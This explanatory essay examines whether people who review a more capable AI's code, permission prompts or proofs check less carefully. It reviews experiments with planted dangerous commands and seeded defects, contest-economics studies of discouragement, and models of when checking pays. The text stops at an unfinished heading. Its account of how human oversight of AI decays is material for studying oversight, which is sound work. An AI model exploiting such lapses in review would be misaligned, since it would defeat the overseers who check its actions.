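# Does working beside a superior AI erode the effort of the people who oversee it?

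## What reviewers are asked to do, and how their effort is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks what the system produces or does and can change or stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts monitoring, validating, intervening in and overriding automated behaviour as forms of oversight, and notes that the European Union's AI Act mandates oversight as a main safeguard. A reviewer is a person whose job is to accept, correct or stop an AI system's output or actions.

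The case for having a reviewer is simplest when the reviewer knows the task better than the AI does, but in parts of programming and mathematics this is no longer usual. Reviewers there often check a superior AI, meaning one that is more accurate on the task overall than the reviewer would be alone but may still make errors the reviewer could catch. The worry is that these reviewers try less hard. Before asking whether they do, it helps to know what the job involves and how a drop in effort could be detected.

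### Reviewing code and proofs

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reads before it merges into the main code. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code at Anthropic, the company that develops it. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (which the company thinks overstates the gain in productivity), mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work. Human review has become a bottleneck as a result.

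AI does part of the reviewing too. A team of agents, AI programs that act with some independence, comments on nearly every pull request at Anthropic. These agents do not approve any requests, which the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says is "still a human call". Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* says that the human role depends on risk. People must approve every change to some codebases, while in others Claude reviews and merges code and people check a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals. A reviewer may therefore be reading either a change itself or one AI's verdict on a change that another AI wrote.

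Permission prompts are a much smaller unit of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and a user may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts in the middle of other work. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the user has to get something done with the agent and guard against it at the same time. Much of what the user has to judge is also a method that Claude chose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed roughly 400,000 sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

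AI authorship also changes how reviewers divide their time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight review activities by the time each takes. When an AI had written the pull request, running the code to see what it does moved up by about one place, and writing feedback fell by 0.8 of a place. Ranks show only the relative time spent on each activity, so a reviewer who had halved their total review time could report the same order.

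Some mathematicians now do a similar job. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper about networks, Claude Opus 5.5 found an initial algorithm and a result showing that the problem is hard. The human authors simplified both, wrote the manuscript, verified the results and took full responsibility for them. This is about as thorough as review gets, since they understood the argument well enough to rebuild it.

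### Better on average

How much a reviewer can add to a superior AI depends on the cases the AI gets wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of reviewers. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

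The AI check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the AI check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and both missed 110. The AI check let 116 dangerous commands through, and a human reviewer could have improved the result only on these. The testers caught about 5% of them. It is unclear how many of the other 110 an alert person would have caught, and whether human review was worth having depends heavily on that number.

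Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have had less reason to care than ordinary users. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the gap is large, and the six commands show that even a much weaker reviewer can be right where the AI is wrong.

How often an AI's judgment beats a researcher's can depend heavily on which cases are compared. Anthropic took moments from real research sessions and had a Claude model judge whether the researcher or an AI had the better next step. In 129 moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the judge chose the strongest model's step 64% of the time. In 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, it chose the models' steps only about 20% of the time. A reviewer who had learned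 from the first group to defer to the AI would have done badly in the second.

### Rival, teammate or reviewer

A person can be a machine's rival, teammate or reviewer, and findings about one role do not necessarily apply to the others. A rival competes with the machine for a prize, a rank or a job, so the machine's good performance lowers the person's chance of winning. A teammate contributes alongside the machine to a shared result, so the machine's good performance makes the person's contribution less necessary. A reviewer checks the machine's output and adds value only where it is wrong. A better machine leaves the reviewer with fewer errors to find, but the two are not competing unless an employer ties the reviewer's pay or standing to a comparison with the machine.

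Most of the evidence on the discouragement effect, a fall in effort caused by facing a stronger rival, comes from people who were competing, but people who oversee an AI are checking its work.

In practice one person may feel both. *When AI builds itself* quotes an anonymous Anthropic employee as saying that on good days "everything is automated and better and faster than I ever will be". A beaten rival might say the same, but engineers at Anthropic mostly direct and review. The employee adds that on other days everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. One remark is weak evidence of anything general, but this one contains two separate complaints, feeling outclassed and losing track of the work, and only the first has to do with discouragement.

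### Effort, attention, ability and accuracy

Effort is the attention that a reviewer gives to the task and could have given to something else. Attention in the narrower sense is whether the reviewer's mind is on the relevant feature when it matters, and it can lapse even when the reviewer is trying. Ability is what the reviewer could catch at full attention. Accuracy is how many errors the reviewer actually catches and how many correct outputs they leave alone.

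The distinction matters because two reviewers can catch the same share of errors and need different help. The chance of catching an error is roughly the chance that the reviewer looks at the item properly, multiplied by the chance that they recognise the error once they look. A skilled reviewer who would recognise 80% of errors but looks properly at only half the items catches 40%. A less skilled reviewer who looks properly at everything but recognises 40% of errors also catches 40%. Better incentives might help the first reviewer but would do little for the second, who needs training, tools or output that is easier to read.

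Reviewers who clearly make an effort can still lack the ability to review a result. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, a blog on theoretical computer science, describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask an AI model to gather claims scattered across it.

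Programmers report a milder version of the problem. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). The team behind Claude Code has accepted that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

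The permission-prompt experiment looks more like a failure of attention. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Their ability to recognise a clearly dangerous command presumably does not fall that far in one sitting. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

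### A thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong. Two reviewers check the whole set, and neither rejects a correct output.

| | Reviewer who catches 80% of errors | Reviewer who catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 | 4 |
| Errors let through | 2 | 6 |
| Outputs approved | 992 | 996 |
| Approval rate | 99.2% | 99.6% |

A reviewer who catches 40% of errors lets through three times as many as one who catches 80%. But a manager who does not know which outputs were wrong will struggle to tell them apart, because both approve nearly everything and look idle. If 1% of outputs are wrong, at random, the 80% reviewer has about a 45% chance of rejecting nothing in the first 100 outputs, and the 40% reviewer about a 67% chance, so the manager can learn little from an unbroken run of approvals. False alarms can make the two even harder to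 distinguish. Over 1,000 outputs, the stronger reviewer would correctly reject eight on average and the weaker reviewer four, but if the weaker reviewer also rejects four good outputs, both totals are eight.

A more accurate AI makes the two even harder to tell apart. At one error per thousand, the manager would need 10,000 outputs to see the same difference of four rejections.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figure for real use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through reflexively. They may well do so, but most prompts probably concern safe commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they engage more with plans, though people can reject a plan that has no errors because they want something different.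 The planted commands are much better evidence than either rate.

### What time and clicks miss

Counts of review activity have similar problems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 61% received no review. That figure seems to be mostly due to which projects the requests went to. In projects where the study had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones went without review, against 35% of the human-written ones. The study's counts also imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

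The content of the comments did differ. In those shared projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include bare approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me). A comment count therefore combines close reading with instructions to agents and cursory approvals.

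*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) could compare reviewers' activity with their results because the researchers knew where the errors were. They gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided checks did not catch. Participants went beyond the mandatory check in 65 of 71 such tasks and fixed the defect in 28. In five tasks, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their results, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

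People went without typing for 62% of the time in tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% in tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two kinds of task. Software that scored reviewers by their clicks could easily have marked the better work as idleness.

People spent 10.8 minutes on the task when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Part of that gap may exist because someone who finds a defect then has to repair it. A reviewer can also open every item in a list at a normal pace while thinking about something else. In an experiment on circuit-board inspection, time spent did not reveal the loss of attention.

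This leaves the seeded error, a known mistake that someone places among the items under review, as the most direct measure. The dangerous commands and the silent defects were both seeded errors. A seeded error shows whether a reviewer caught it, but not why they missed it. The result also depends heavily on the error chosen. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

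There are three main views of how a superior AI affects a reviewer's effort. According to the discouragement view, people who work beside a machine that is far better than they are get discouraged and give up, as a weak contestant may against a strong one. Others hold that reviewers stop checking because errors become rare but still take a lot of work to find, so reviewers gain little from looking for them. A third view is that less checking is often the right response to a more accurate machine, because people can put the time to better use elsewhere.

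## The view that people give up against a much stronger rival

The discouragement view draws on the economics of contests, in which people spend effort or money to raise their chance of winning a prize, and losers do not get back what they spent. Someone who will probably lose whatever they do gains little from extra effort. If they can see that they are outclassed, they may sensibly hold back, even if they are not lazy or demoralised.

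The view also has an emotional version. Losing hurts more when a person expected to win, so people can protect themselves by keeping their hopes low, which gives them less reason to try. Economists have turned both versions into models with numerical predictions.

### The standard contest

Suppose two people compete for a prize worth V, and effort works like buying lottery tickets. The weaker player gets one ticket per unit of effort and the stronger player gets a tickets. If the weaker player spends x and the stronger player spends y, the weaker player wins with probability x/(x + ay) and has an expected profit of

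Vx/(x + ay) − x

Each player keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. For the weaker player this happens when Vay/(x + ay)² = 1, and for the stronger player when Vax/(x + ay)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, so the two players spend the same amount:

x = y = Va/(1 + a)²

With a prize of 100, this gives the following results.

| Stronger player's advantage (a) | Effort by each player | Weaker player's chance of winning | Weaker player's expected profit |
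|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 1 |

Effort falls by 64% as the stronger player's advantage grows from 1 to 9. The weaker player cuts back because their effort has become less effective, while the stronger player does so because they can get the same chance of winning with less work.

Suppose the advantage jumps to 9 while the stronger player is still spending 25, and so holds 225 tickets. The weaker player's first unit of effort buys about a 0.4% chance of winning 100. That is an expected return of about 0.4, less than the unit spent, so the weaker player should spend nothing. The stronger player can then ease off, which makes a little effort worthwhile for the weaker player again, and the two settle at 9 each.

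A machine does not ease off to save effort, which arguably strengthens the case for discouragement. If the rival's effort is always 25 and its advantage is a, the weaker player's best effort is 50√a − 25a, which reaches zero when a = 4. In this model, a person should stop trying against a rival that has a fourfold advantage and never eases off.

### Disappointment

A stronger rival in the ticket contest dilutes every unit of the weaker player's effort. Gill and Prowse (2012), in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, designed a contest without this dilution, to see whether a hard-working rival would still put people off. Each player's probability of winning was

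p = (own score − rival's score + 50)/100

One more point adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, whatever the rival scores. If the prize is $2, the point is worth 2 cents against any rival, so people who care only about money and effort should work equally hard against all of them. The same is true of people who dislike risk or enjoy winning for its own sake, because those tastes change how much better winning is than losing, and that difference does not depend on the rival's score. Even people with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, should work equally hard against every rival if they measure losses from a fixed reference point.

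The prediction changes if the reference point is what the person currently expects to win. Someone with probability p of winning a prize v expects pv. If they win, they get v and a pleasant surprise of (1 − p)v. If they lose, they get nothing and a disappointment of pv, which they weigh λ times as heavily as a gain. After weighting each outcome by its probability and subtracting the cost of effort, C(e), their utility is

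U = −C(e) + pv + p(1 − p)v − λ(1 − p)pv

which rearranges to

U = −C(e) + (2 − λ)pv + (λ − 1)p²v

This notation comes from *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the contest to a robot rival. Without loss aversion, λ is 1 and the squared term vanishes, leaving only the expected prize, pv. When λ is above 1, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth more to people whose chance is already good. The table shows what one more point is worth to someone who has scored 20 and is playing for $2.

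| Rival's score | Chance of winning | Value of one more point, λ = 1 | Value of one more point, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 2.0 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 20 | 50% | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 45 | 25% | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cent |

When a loss-averse person faces the rival who scored 45, another point makes a win slightly more likely but also raises their hopes, and they will probably lose anyway. When they face the rival who scored 5, another point mostly protects them from an upsetting defeat. They therefore have 2.6 times as much reason to keep working against the weaker rival, although the money at stake is the same.

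### Sliders

Gill and Prowse tested this on 120 students in Oxford. Students had two minutes to drag as many of 48 on-screen sliders as they could to exactly the halfway mark. Half the students always went first, and the other half saw their rival's score before they started. They played ten paid rounds, each against a new rival for a random prize between £0.10 and £3.90.

For prizes under £2, the rival's score had no statistically significant effect on the second player's score. For the top prize, a rival who placed 40 more sliders reduced the second player's score by about 6, or 24% of the average score of 25. But 40 sliders is nearly the whole range of scores in the experiment. By the same estimate, a rival who placed seven more sliders, about one standard deviation, reduced the second player's score by about one.

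Gill and Prowse also fitted the disappointment model to the data. For the same difference of 40 sliders at the top prize, it gave smaller effects, with a 10% fall for a person of average loss aversion and a 20% fall for someone much more loss averse. They estimated that about 17% of people instead work harder when the rival has done well. Confusion about the rules probably does not explain the result, since 90% of a separate group of 60 students answered all ten questions about the odds correctly.

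The average loss aversion they estimated corresponds to a λ of about 2.7 in the formula above. Oddly, this implies that anyone whose chance of winning is below about 21% would rather not improve it, even if doing so took no effort, because the extra hope would hurt more than the extra chance is worth. Few pairs in the experiment were that uneven, so the data are weak evidence of whether people really behave this way, and the estimate is a poor guide to what happens when someone is hopelessly outclassed.

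A larger replication did not find the effect. In *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2018) ran the contest with 540 students in Nottingham, in three waves. Some students faced another person's score, while others had to beat a "given number" with no human rival. A higher target did not reliably reduce effort in either version, and the two groups behaved much alike.

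The Nottingham students also barely responded to the prizes. They placed about as many sliders for a few pence as for several pounds, presumably because they found the task mildly absorbing or felt that they had come to do it. If people do not care about the prize, a worse chance of winning it should not put them off. The replication may therefore show that sliders are a poor way to study incentives, rather than that disappointment has no effect. Still, the replication was much larger than the original, whose result was based on 59 people, so it should probably count for more.

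### Lottery tickets

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the ticket contest with 192 students in Munich. In each round, students had 600 points, worth €6, and could spend as many as they liked on tickets. They played 20 rounds for a prize of 200 points and then 10 for a prize of 1,000. In some sessions everyone got one ticket per point, and in the others one player in each pair got two.

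The formula predicts that both players in an unequal pair will spend 11% less than equal players. The stronger players hardly cut back. For the large prize, they spent 259 points on average, against 260 in the equal contest. The weaker players spent 191, which is 26.5% less than in the equal contest. For the small prize, the weaker players spent 10.4% less, but this difference was statistically significant only after March and Sahm controlled for personal characteristics.

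So the weaker players reacted more strongly than the formula predicts, at least when the prize was large, and the stronger players reacted less strongly than it predicts. March and Sahm's explanation is again disappointment. Favourites expect to win and would hate to lose, so they keep spending, while underdogs have lower hopes and so less disappointment to avoid. This fits the averages, but March and Sahm did not measure the players' expectations.

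The weaker players' average spending on the large prize rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. People may have got over their discouragement with practice, or the later players may simply have been bolder. The players swapped roles halfway through, and March and Sahm had assigned the more cautious half of each group to the weaker role first.

*Inequality and Competitive Effort* (Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the opposite. The experiment also used ticket contests, and it compared unequal abilities with unequal resources and unequal prizes. Total spending was highest when abilities were unequal, and the disadvantaged players competed very aggressively. In a second experiment, which varied the size of the disadvantage, disadvantaged players were volatile, either giving up or matching their opponents. Fallucchi and colleagues attribute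 this to a desire to win that has little to do with the money.

March and Sahm's data may contain the same split. In the contest for the large prize, the weaker players spent an average of 191 points, with a standard deviation of 209, while equal players spent an average of 260, with a standard deviation of 149. The weaker players evidently behaved very differently from one another, and the 26.5% fall in average spending could come from everyone easing off a little or from a minority quitting. The difference matters to an employer because a general pay rise might do little to motivate a few people who have stopped altogether.

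In both ticket experiments, "effort" means the money that people risk. The experimenters assigned some people worse odds, so those people were not actually less able, and nobody had to concentrate. These studies are good tests of how people respond to poor odds, but they cannot show what it is like for people to learn that someone else is much better at their job.

### Golfers and Tiger Woods

The best-known study of this in sport is by the economist Jennifer Brown, who published the final version in 2011. She compared golfers' scores in PGA Tour tournaments from 1999 to 2006 with and without Tiger Woods in the field. Woods was so dominant in those years that his presence greatly reduced everyone else's chance of winning.

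Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) reports that golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round when Tiger Woods was playing and about 0.8 strokes worse over the four rounds. The better players, who qualified automatically for tour events, scored nearly one stroke worse, while the others, most of whom had no realistic chance of winning anyway, scored about the same.

A professional takes roughly 280 strokes over four rounds, so 0.8 strokes is about 0.3%. But golfers finish close together, and small differences can be worth a lot of money. Brown calculated that Woods would have earned $43.2 million instead of $48.1 million over the period if the better players had not played worse against him.

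Brown interprets the worse scores as reduced effort, such as less practice and less careful study of the course. Two findings support this. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, and the other golfers did not seem to be taking bigger risks to catch up. Harder courses are also an unlikely explanation, since they should have hurt the weaker golfers as well. But nobody observed the golfers' effort directly, and some tour players told Brown that the problem was trying too hard, which can also worsen a golfer's score.

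Other economists dispute that the effect exists. Connolly and Rendleman (2014), in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, reanalysed the golf data and concluded that Brown's design was flawed and that a corrected version shows no superstar effect. They objected, according to the summary in Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, that Brown's result does not survive changes to the sample, the addition of missing tournaments, or a correction for the conditions that golfers in the same tournament share. That last correction matters because a windy weekend makes everyone's score worse, so a hundred bad scores from it are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Brown had checked a version of this correction and reported similar results, so the two sides disagree about how much difference it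 makes.

An earlier paper by Connolly and Rendleman, *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods and Does Phil Mickelson Really Choke?* (2008), did find that Woods affected other players. It estimated that golfers in Woods's group between 1998 and 2001 scored 0.462 strokes per round worse than normal, with only a small effect on the rest of the field. That sounds more like nerves than a decision to save effort. But another team used the tour's partly random pairings and found no harm from playing alongside Woods.

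In a study published in 2020, Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis of men's golf and extended it to women's golf and men's and women's alpine skiing, each of which had its own dominant athlete. They found little robust evidence of a superstar effect in any of the four. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's but too uncertain to rule out zero, which weakens Brown's result without contradicting it. In women's skiing, they found weak evidence that lower-ranked competitors did better when the star was present.

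Golf may also be a poor place to look for a fall in effort, because tournaments pay many of the players, whereas the standard contest has one prize. Someone who cannot beat Woods can still play for second place. Babington and colleagues describe a three-player model in which one star is so dominant that the other two compete for second prize as if the star were not there. A fall in effort should be easier to see when the loser gets little or nothing.

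Professional darts comes closer to that, since each match knocks one player out. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 matches between 2010 and 2020. Opponents take turns and cannot interfere with each other's throws, and the draw randomly pairs many stronger players with weaker ones. The weaker player performed worse as the gap in ability grew, even when the gap was moderate, while the stronger player performed slightly better. The rules also give one player a head start. The weaker player did better with it, and the stronger player did no worse.

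This is probably the best field evidence for discouragement. The head start is especially useful because it improves the weaker player's chances without changing either player's skill. The evidence does not prove that weaker players were trying less, since a better chance of winning might also calm their nerves. But the pattern matches March and Sahm's result, in which the weaker side reduced its effort and the stronger side did not.

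### Does theory require discouragement?

Discouragement is not a general consequence of unequal contests, though economists often treat it as one. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) examines the models in common use and finds that only the ticket contest and its mathematical equivalents follow the usual story exactly. In the ticket contest, the weaker player cuts back, the stronger player follows, and the two always spend the same amount. Drugov and Ryvkin call it a "knife-edge case". In other models, inequality can raise total effort, and whether it does can depend on how one player becomes stronger.

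In one of their examples, scores depend on effort plus luck. The stronger player's effort counts *a* times as much as it would in an equal contest, and the weaker player's counts 1/*a* times as much. If equal players would each exert 1 unit of effort, the stronger player now exerts *a* units and the weaker player 1/*a*. With *a* = 1.1, their efforts are 1.1 and 0.91, so the total rises slightly, from 2 to 2.01. The example works only for small gaps, because an advantage of more than about 13% would push the stronger player's chance of winning above 100%.

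Total effort has gone up in this example, but the weaker player is still trying less, which is consistent with the discouragement view. Much of this literature is about total effort, because the organiser of a contest usually wants as much output as possible, but for anyone worried about the outclassed person, the relevant measure is that person's effort alone.

Some of the other models do not predict discouragement. In one, a stronger rival makes both players work harder. In another, where ability acts as a head start, the rival's ability has no effect on a player's effort. Drugov and Ryvkin's proof therefore means that nobody can infer discouragement just from one side being much better, though it does not show that discouragement is rare in practice.

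### Does the size of the gap decide the direction?

The results may conflict because a slightly better rival spurs people on, while a much better one makes them give up. Chess is a good test of this because computers can grade every move. Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, analysed more than two million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019, covering five stars who dominated to different degrees, including Bobby Fischer, Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. They measured how far each move fell short of the computer's choice and used a neural network to compare positions of similar difficulty.

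They found that players always made more mistakes than expected when facing the star. When players faced each other in a tournament the star had also entered, the effect depended on how much better the star was. A star who was only somewhat better improved their play, most of all among those ranked just below, while one who was far better made the top players' results worse.

So the size of the gap seems to determine whether effort rises or falls for people who share a tournament with a star, but not for people who are playing against one. The darts results fit this pattern, since weaker players did worse even at moderate gaps. March and Sahm's weaker players also reduced their effort when their rival had only a twofold advantage.

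Whether effort can still change the result may explain discouragement better than the size of the gap does. A player just behind a slightly better star can win the tournament if the star plays badly, so that player has reason to keep trying. The weaker golfers in Brown's study were furthest behind Woods and showed no effect, perhaps because they were never competing for first place. If so, discouragement should be worst among people who would have had a real chance without the star, and a bigger gap will not always make it worse.

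An underdog's effort also depends on how much they stand to gain from winning. In Bilen and Matros's model of a game against the star, the underdog may gain more from winning than the star does, as happens with chess ratings. If the underdog's prize is ten times the star's, the underdog works harder as the star improves, until the star is about 1.8 times as able, and then starts to cut back. The underdog's chance of winning falls throughout, even while their effort is rising.

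The chess results also call for caution because Bilen and Matros observed mistakes, not effort. Players might have made more mistakes against Fischer because they had given up, because they were frightened, or because he set them problems that the measure of difficulty did not capture.

### How strong the effect is

Among humans, the discouragement effect is probably real but modest, and it depends heavily on the setting. It is most believable for the weaker side of a direct contest with a single valuable prize. Even there, laboratory estimates range from no effect in the Nottingham replication to a drop in effort of about a quarter among March and Sahm's weaker players, and Fallucchi and colleagues found that some disadvantaged players competed harder. The evidence that a star discourages a whole field of competitors is weaker still. In golf, the effect, if it exists, is a fraction of a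 percent of the score.

None of these studies found that most people give up when they face someone better. Some do, but others work harder, and the average hides both responses. The effect also depends on there being a prize that the stronger side can take away. The loss-averse player in Gill and Prowse's model works less because a high-scoring rival makes winning less likely. If the rival's score didn't affect the prize, the same loss-averse player would have no reason to work less.

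## The view that reviewers stop checking because checking stops paying

Reviewers whose pay does not depend on beating the AI may still have a reason to work less as it improves, because each check becomes less likely to find an error.

Suppose a check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and catching an error is worth $20 to them. If one output in ten is wrong, the average check is worth $2, so they should make it. If one in a hundred is wrong, it is worth 20 cents, so they should skip it. To make checking worthwhile again, an employer would have to raise the value of each catch to more than $100. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who similarly find that the pay needed to keep people consistently vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

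This view predicts the same decline in checking for a reviewer who admires the AI, resents it or has never thought about how they compare with it.

### A model of when to check

Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turned this idea into a model of a recruiter who screens job applicants with an AI's help. An applicant is either good enough to hire or not, and in the example below the two are equally likely. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Good applicants' scores follow the density

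f(s) = a·sᵃ⁻¹

and bad applicants' scores follow the mirror image,

f(s) = a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹

The number a measures the AI's precision. When a = 1, good and bad applicants are equally likely to get any given score, so the score is useless. As a grows, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and bad applicants' scores near 0. Someone who hired everyone with a score above one half would be right with probability 1 − 0.5ᵃ, which is the AI's own accuracy.

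After seeing the score, the recruiter can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the applicant is good:

P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can act on this probability or, at a cost C, examine the application properly, which always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Examining therefore yields 1 − C for certain, while following the AI yields, on average, P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Checking is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

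With C = 0.2, the recruiter checks whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. The arithmetic is easiest when a = 2, because P then equals s. At that value the AI's own accuracy is 75%, and the recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, or 60% of applicants. The other 40% get the AI's verdict, which is wrong for one in ten of them, so the pair makes mistakes on 4% of all applicants, for a joint accuracy of 96%.

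| AI's own accuracy | Applicants the recruiter checks | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy minus the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 80.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| 82% | 39% | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| 88% | 26% | 96.3% | 91.1% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

Joint accuracy falls and then rises again as the AI improves. If the AI's score is worthless, the recruiter checks everyone and is always right. The recruiter is also always right when the score is perfect, without checking anyone. In between, the recruiter follows the AI on some applicants and the AI is sometimes wrong, so joint accuracy must be lower than at either extreme.

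The dip in this example is shallow, at about three percentage points. The recruiter is also behaving sensibly, because the last column, which is what the recruiter cares about, rises all the way down the table. An employer who cares only about accuracy, and does not pay for the recruiter's effort, would get better results from the 65% AI than from the 88% one. An employer who pays by the hour might not choose the 65% AI.

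### When careful checking is fallible

The model assumes that a careful recruiter always finds the truth and so is never worse than the AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out a superior AI, and says that if careful recruiters could make mistakes, the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped. That change matters more than this description suggests.

Suppose that a recruiter who examines an application is right 90% of the time, whatever the AI's score, and that the effort of checking still counts as 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so it is worthwhile only when the AI's score leaves the likelier verdict with a probability below 70%. With a worthless AI, the recruiter checks everyone and is right 90% of the time. Joint accuracy falls to 86.7% with the 65% AI, then rises to 87.0% with the 75% AI, 89.6% with the 82% AI, 92.2% with the 88% AI and 97.9% with the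 97% AI.

So an AI leaves this recruiter less accurate than careful work alone only if it is less accurate than a careful recruiter. With a better AI, the pair beats the careful recruiter even though the human rarely checks. If checking took no effort, the same recruiter would check a few more of the doubtful cases and reach 98.4% with the 97% AI. Reluctance to make an effort therefore lowers accuracy by half a percentage point here, which is a much smaller problem than the original model suggests.

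Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underrate the AI make more accurate joint decisions, because distrust makes them check more. This result also fails when people who make an effort can still be wrong. A recruiter who distrusted the 97%-accurate AI so much that they checked everyone and relied on their own judgment would be right 90% of the time.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models fallible checking in a different way. The reviewer searches a draft for an error, and the longer they look, the likelier they are to find it. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

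1 − e^(−V/κ)

The AI makes an error with probability q. Repairing a found error takes R minutes, and dealing with a missed one takes c minutes. After V minutes of searching, the chance that an error is still there is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute is worth the time only while that chance is greater than κ/(c − R), so the reviewer should stop when it falls to that level.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, while one that escapes takes 600 minutes to deal with. Checking is therefore worth the time only while more than about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. If it is wrong in 1%, they should spend about 50 seconds. Either way, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain errors. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the reviewer should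 not check at all.

In Lijo's model, a better AI makes the work faster and never makes it less accurate, provided the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. Lijo's reviewer can look for a little longer or a little less, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiter must either spend a fixed amount of effort to be certain or not check at all. The prediction that better AI lowers joint accuracy therefore requires something like an all-or-nothing check, in addition to a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits.

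Trusting the AI too much does reliably cause harm in Lijo's model. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes it is wrong in 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Those errors take up more time than the reviewer saved, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and in none when the instructions gave the true rate. It also tended to check nearly everything or nearly nothing, which is closer to Dell'Acqua's assumption than to Lijo's. But the reviewer was a language model with explicit costs in its prompt, so the experiment is not evidence of how people behave.

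### The recruiters

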